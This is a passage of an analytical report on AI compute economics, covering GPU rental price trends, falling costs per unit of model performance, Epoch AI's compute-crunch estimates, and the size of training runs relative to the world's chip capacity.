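| Period | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.50–3.10 | 2.80 |
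| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 |

The rent for an H100 fell as the chip aged until autumn 2025, then rose by almost 40% in five months, although most people in the market had expected Blackwell to push it down further. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives several reasons. Software agents and image generators needed far more computing. Memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new installations. AI laboratories also renewed the contracts on their old chips, so few H100s returned to the market. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals and sells data about them, so it has an interest in an active market, but other sources report the same rise.

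Rents rose more for newer chips. Between January and autumn 2026, they rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to data from the price tracker Ornn reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The H200 has the same calculating circuits as the H100, so customers were paying for its extra memory and bandwidth.

Even six-year-old A100s cost more to rent than they did in January. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published the Ornn data, found that rents for every GPU it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than if they had fallen steadily to zero over six years. This supports the longer estimates of how long AI chips stay in use, at least while chips are scarce. However, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that rents for the oldest group of GPUs fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026.

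The price of renting the same chip varies widely with the seller and the contract. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon charged $5.97 for H100s that customers reserved and paid for in advance, up from $5.19 in August, according to IntuitionLabs. Prices are so hard to compare that S&P Global Energy, which has long published reference prices for fuels and electricity, began daily price assessments for four NVIDIA chips in December.

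The shortage showed signs of easing in late November. SpaceX cut its price for small, short-term Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12 (Sen, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, 2026). Anthropic also reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering those chips for about $5 an hour from early 2027, while Ornn's price at the time was $6.53.

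Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising for large ones suited to training, according to ITHome's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026). He was trying to rent out large clusters himself. Analysts at New Street Research also doubt that prices are collapsing, and think SpaceX was bringing small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). A different index put the B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, up 4.7% in a week, and the B300 at $10.85, down 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

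### The price of a fixed level of performance

Most AI users care about the price of getting a task done, not how many operations a dollar buys. Researchers measure that price by choosing a score on a test and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date.

Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a given score on a test has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a fall of only about 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models, using price data from Epoch AI and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

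Part of the gap is probably because Epoch AI compares prices per token, while Gundlach and colleagues compare the cost of running a whole test. Suppose an old model charges $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens per answer, while a new one charges $0.50 but uses 5,000 tokens, including its reasoning. The price per token has fallen 20-fold, but the price per answer, which matters more to the customer, has fallen only 4-fold. The choice of test also matters, since the 900-fold figure is the most extreme of Epoch AI's milestones.

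Gundlach and colleagues warn that much of the recent progress on tests came from more expensive models. An old level of performance can become very cheap while the best available performance costs more than ever.

Better hardware explains only a small part of the fall in AI prices. If chips do 1.49 times as much per dollar each year, the remaining 3.4- to 6.7-fold annual fall must come from smaller models that match larger old ones, faster software and lower profit margins (own arithmetic). This also explains how AI could become cheaper even as the rent of an H100 rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. If better models and software cut the computing needed for a task 3.4-fold a year, they cut it 1.67-fold over those five months, so the task still became about 17% cheaper.

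### Is a compute crunch coming?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce and compares that with demand. It considers a hypothetical case in which all of NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 chips run a single model, Kimi K2.6, and each user receives at least 35 tokens per second. There were 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI capacity. Kimi K2.6 is a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

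Each request has two stages. First the chips read the prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. Then they write the answer, and here memory bandwidth is the limit. Reading 500 GB of parameters at the 576 TB/s of a 72-chip rack takes 0.87 milliseconds per token, or about 0.87 seconds for a 1,000-token answer. A batch of users shares that reading, so for B users with 8,000-token prompts on a GB200 rack:

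calculation time ≈ 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory time ≈ 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The two can overlap, so the longer one determines the speed. They take equally long with a batch of about 870 users. A larger batch produces no more tokens per second, because calculation then limits the rack. Epoch AI also assumes speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together.

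Epoch AI then compared its formula with 111 real tests from SemiAnalysis. The chips reached about 65% of their peak calculating speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, which lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

The number of tokens the chips could generate depends heavily on prompt length. They could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, which are typical for coding agents, and only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. A longer prompt has more tokens to process, and each token takes more work because the model relates it to all the others.

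Epoch AI's evidence on demand includes an estimate by the research group Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second, including prompts. We calculated how much of the supply this traffic would use if every request had the same length. We also calculated how long supply would meet demand if demand grew 10-fold a year and supply grew 3.4-fold, the rates Epoch AI found.

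| Prompt and answer (tokens) | Supply (output tokens per second) | World traffic (output tokens per second) | Share of supply | Supply runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 3% | 3.3 years |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 200 million | 3% | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 40 million | 8% | 2.3 years |

By this measure a shortage is still years away, but the second kind of evidence suggests that it is much closer. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If all of the about 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it this heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The upper figure is eight times what the chips could supply with the longest prompts.

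Epoch AI concludes that a capacity shortage is probably near for long-prompt work such as coding agents. It expects the price of tokens from the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller models. Those users needn't lose capability, because small models will soon match today's best. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain and notes that nobody outside the AI companies knows the size of the models handling today's traffic.

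The rise in chip rents during 2026 and Anthropic's reduced quotas at peak hours show that chips were already scarce. The traffic figures are compatible with this scarcity because developers use many chips for research, their best models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, and demand is much higher at some hours than others.

The estimate for long prompts is probably too pessimistic, however, because it assumes that no request reuses a stored conversation. If supply grew 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index did in the year to mid-2026, the dates in the table would be about a year later (own arithmetic). Epoch AI estimated in October that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models (*The finances of AI*). That is between one and six agents for each of the world's 30 million software engineers (own arithmetic). With efficient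 open models, the same memory would run billions of agents.

### Training runs and the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates that the number of operations used to train the largest language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold. Training costs have risen more slowly, by 3.5-fold a year, because chips now perform more operations per dollar.

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed does about 5.1 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 98,000 H100e, or 0.8% of the 12.2 million sold by June 2025. At 16-bit precision, the run would need twice as many, about two thirds of the roughly 300,000 H100e in Colossus 1.

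The compute used for a training run grows 5-fold a year and the world's capacity about 2.5-fold, so the share of capacity that one run needs doubles every year. The table extends both trends, with each run lasting 100 days (own arithmetic). The last column shows the result if training compute grows only 2.9-fold a year after mid-2027.

| Middle of | Operations in the largest run | World capacity (million H100e) | Share for one run | Share with slower growth after 2027 |
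|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 12 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 31 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 76 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 6 × 10²⁸ | 190 | 6% | 4% |
| 2029 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 480 | 13% | 4% |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 1,190 | 26% | 5% |

A developer can only use chips that it owns or rents, so the trend becomes implausible well before one run needs every chip in the world. OpenAI, the largest user, had about 11% of the running capacity at the end of 2025. It would reach its limit in the first half of 2027 if it put a quarter of its chips into one run, or around spring 2029 if it doubled its share of the world's chips and put half of its chips into one run.

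AI developers' shares of the world's computing capacity are likely to rise. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of that capacity and grow a third faster than the total. They reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

The 5-fold trend may also slow earlier because training runs could stop getting longer. According to Epoch AI, longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but this could end around 2027, since a developer that trains for too long ends up with an outdated model. Without that third, measured logarithmically, the largest run would grow 2.9-fold a year (own arithmetic). It would then grow only slightly faster than the world's capacity and need about 5% of it in 2030.

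The trend may already have slowed. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 from earlier that year. Epoch AI has little data on the leading companies' models since early 2025, so larger runs may have happened without outsiders knowing. Enough hardware exists for them, since a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations would need about a third of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI now estimates at 1.5 million H100e.

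### How developers divide their chips

A developer uses its chips for three purposes. Researchers run many small experiments to compare training methods. The developer then uses the best method in a final run to train the model it releases. Other chips then run that model for customers.

The final training run uses a small part of total computing capacity. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 400,000 H100e to 1.7 million during 2025, an average of roughly 0.9 million. At 30% of peak speed, those chips could do about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations in the year. A run as large as Grok 4 would have used about 3% of that, or 6% if the chips ran at 16-bit precision (own arithmetic). Even several such runs would leave most of the capacity for experiments and serving customers.

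Developers spend heavily on experiments because a final training run is expensive to repeat. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas called these experiments essential before a long run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that companies put "a lot of total compute" into finding out which training recipes work best.

The boundary between research and running models is also becoming less clear. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use, at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Those agents run finished models to develop the next ones.

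### More capacity or better algorithms?

Epoch AI describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". Since 2020 the compute used to train the leading models has grown about 10,000-fold, and models trained with more compute have consistently performed better. This correlation alone is weak evidence that scale drove the progress, because training methods and data improved over the same years.

A stronger argument that capacity matters is that researchers find better algorithms by experiment, and experiments need chips. A company with twice the chips can test twice as many ideas, or test them at a more realistic scale. If this is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from capacity.

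Grok 4 is evidence that more computing power does not always produce a more capable model. It had more pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. According to Transformer, some suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are another example. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The new method also needed computing power, both for training and for the longer answers, so the faster progress doesn't show that capacity is unimportant.

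China is the closest thing to a natural experiment in developing AI with fewer chips. Its companies own perhaps 5–13% of the world's AI capacity, but in May the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored only 8 points below GPT-5.5 on the index. That is about seven months of progress at the recent rate (own arithmetic). In October Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was also six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills. This suggests that a company can follow the leaders with far fewer chips, but it doesn't show that the company could have led, because a follower can copy published methods and skip the leaders' failed experiments.

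Among the leaders, the rankings by capacity and performance don't match well. OpenAI and Anthropic had the best models on the index in September 2026, but they ranked first and third by estimated capacity at the end of 2025, with Google DeepMind second. Meta had almost as much capacity as Anthropic and was still trying to catch up in performance.

The size of the final training run therefore seems to be a poor guide to a model's quality. Total capacity for research is probably a better one, but outsiders don't know enough about how companies divide their chips to test this.

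### If supply grew half as fast

If the doubling time of chip sales lengthened from 9 months to 18 at the start of 2027, sales would grow 1.58-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Companies would then have sold about 167 million H100e by the end of 2028, compared with about 300 million on the current trend (own arithmetic).

The price of renting AI chips would probably rise first. If growth in the capacity for running models slowed in the same proportion, from 3.4-fold to about 2.5-fold a year, and demand kept growing 10-fold a year, the ratio of demand to capacity would quadruple each year instead of tripling. Old chips would stay in use longer, and companies would have more reason to develop smaller, cheaper models.

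Training would be affected less at first, because the richest developers could take a larger share of the chips. If training compute kept growing 5-fold a year, a single run would reach 11% of the world's capacity in the summer of 2028 instead of spring 2029 (own arithmetic). Smaller laboratories and ordinary cloud customers would be affected by the shortage earlier, because they would be bidding against much richer companies.

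A slowdown in the growth of computing capacity would slow AI progress more if finding better algorithms also depends on having chips for experiments. As an illustration, if capacity and algorithms each made training 2.5 times as effective every year, the combined gain would be 6.25-fold a year. If capacity growth then fell to 1.58-fold a year while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the combined gain would be 3.95-fold, about three quarters of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms slowed as much as capacity because researchers had fewer chips for experiments, the combined gain would be 2.5-fold, half the old pace on the same scale.

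Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop if capacity grows more slowly, because chips would keep improving and researchers could still train new models on the chips they already had.
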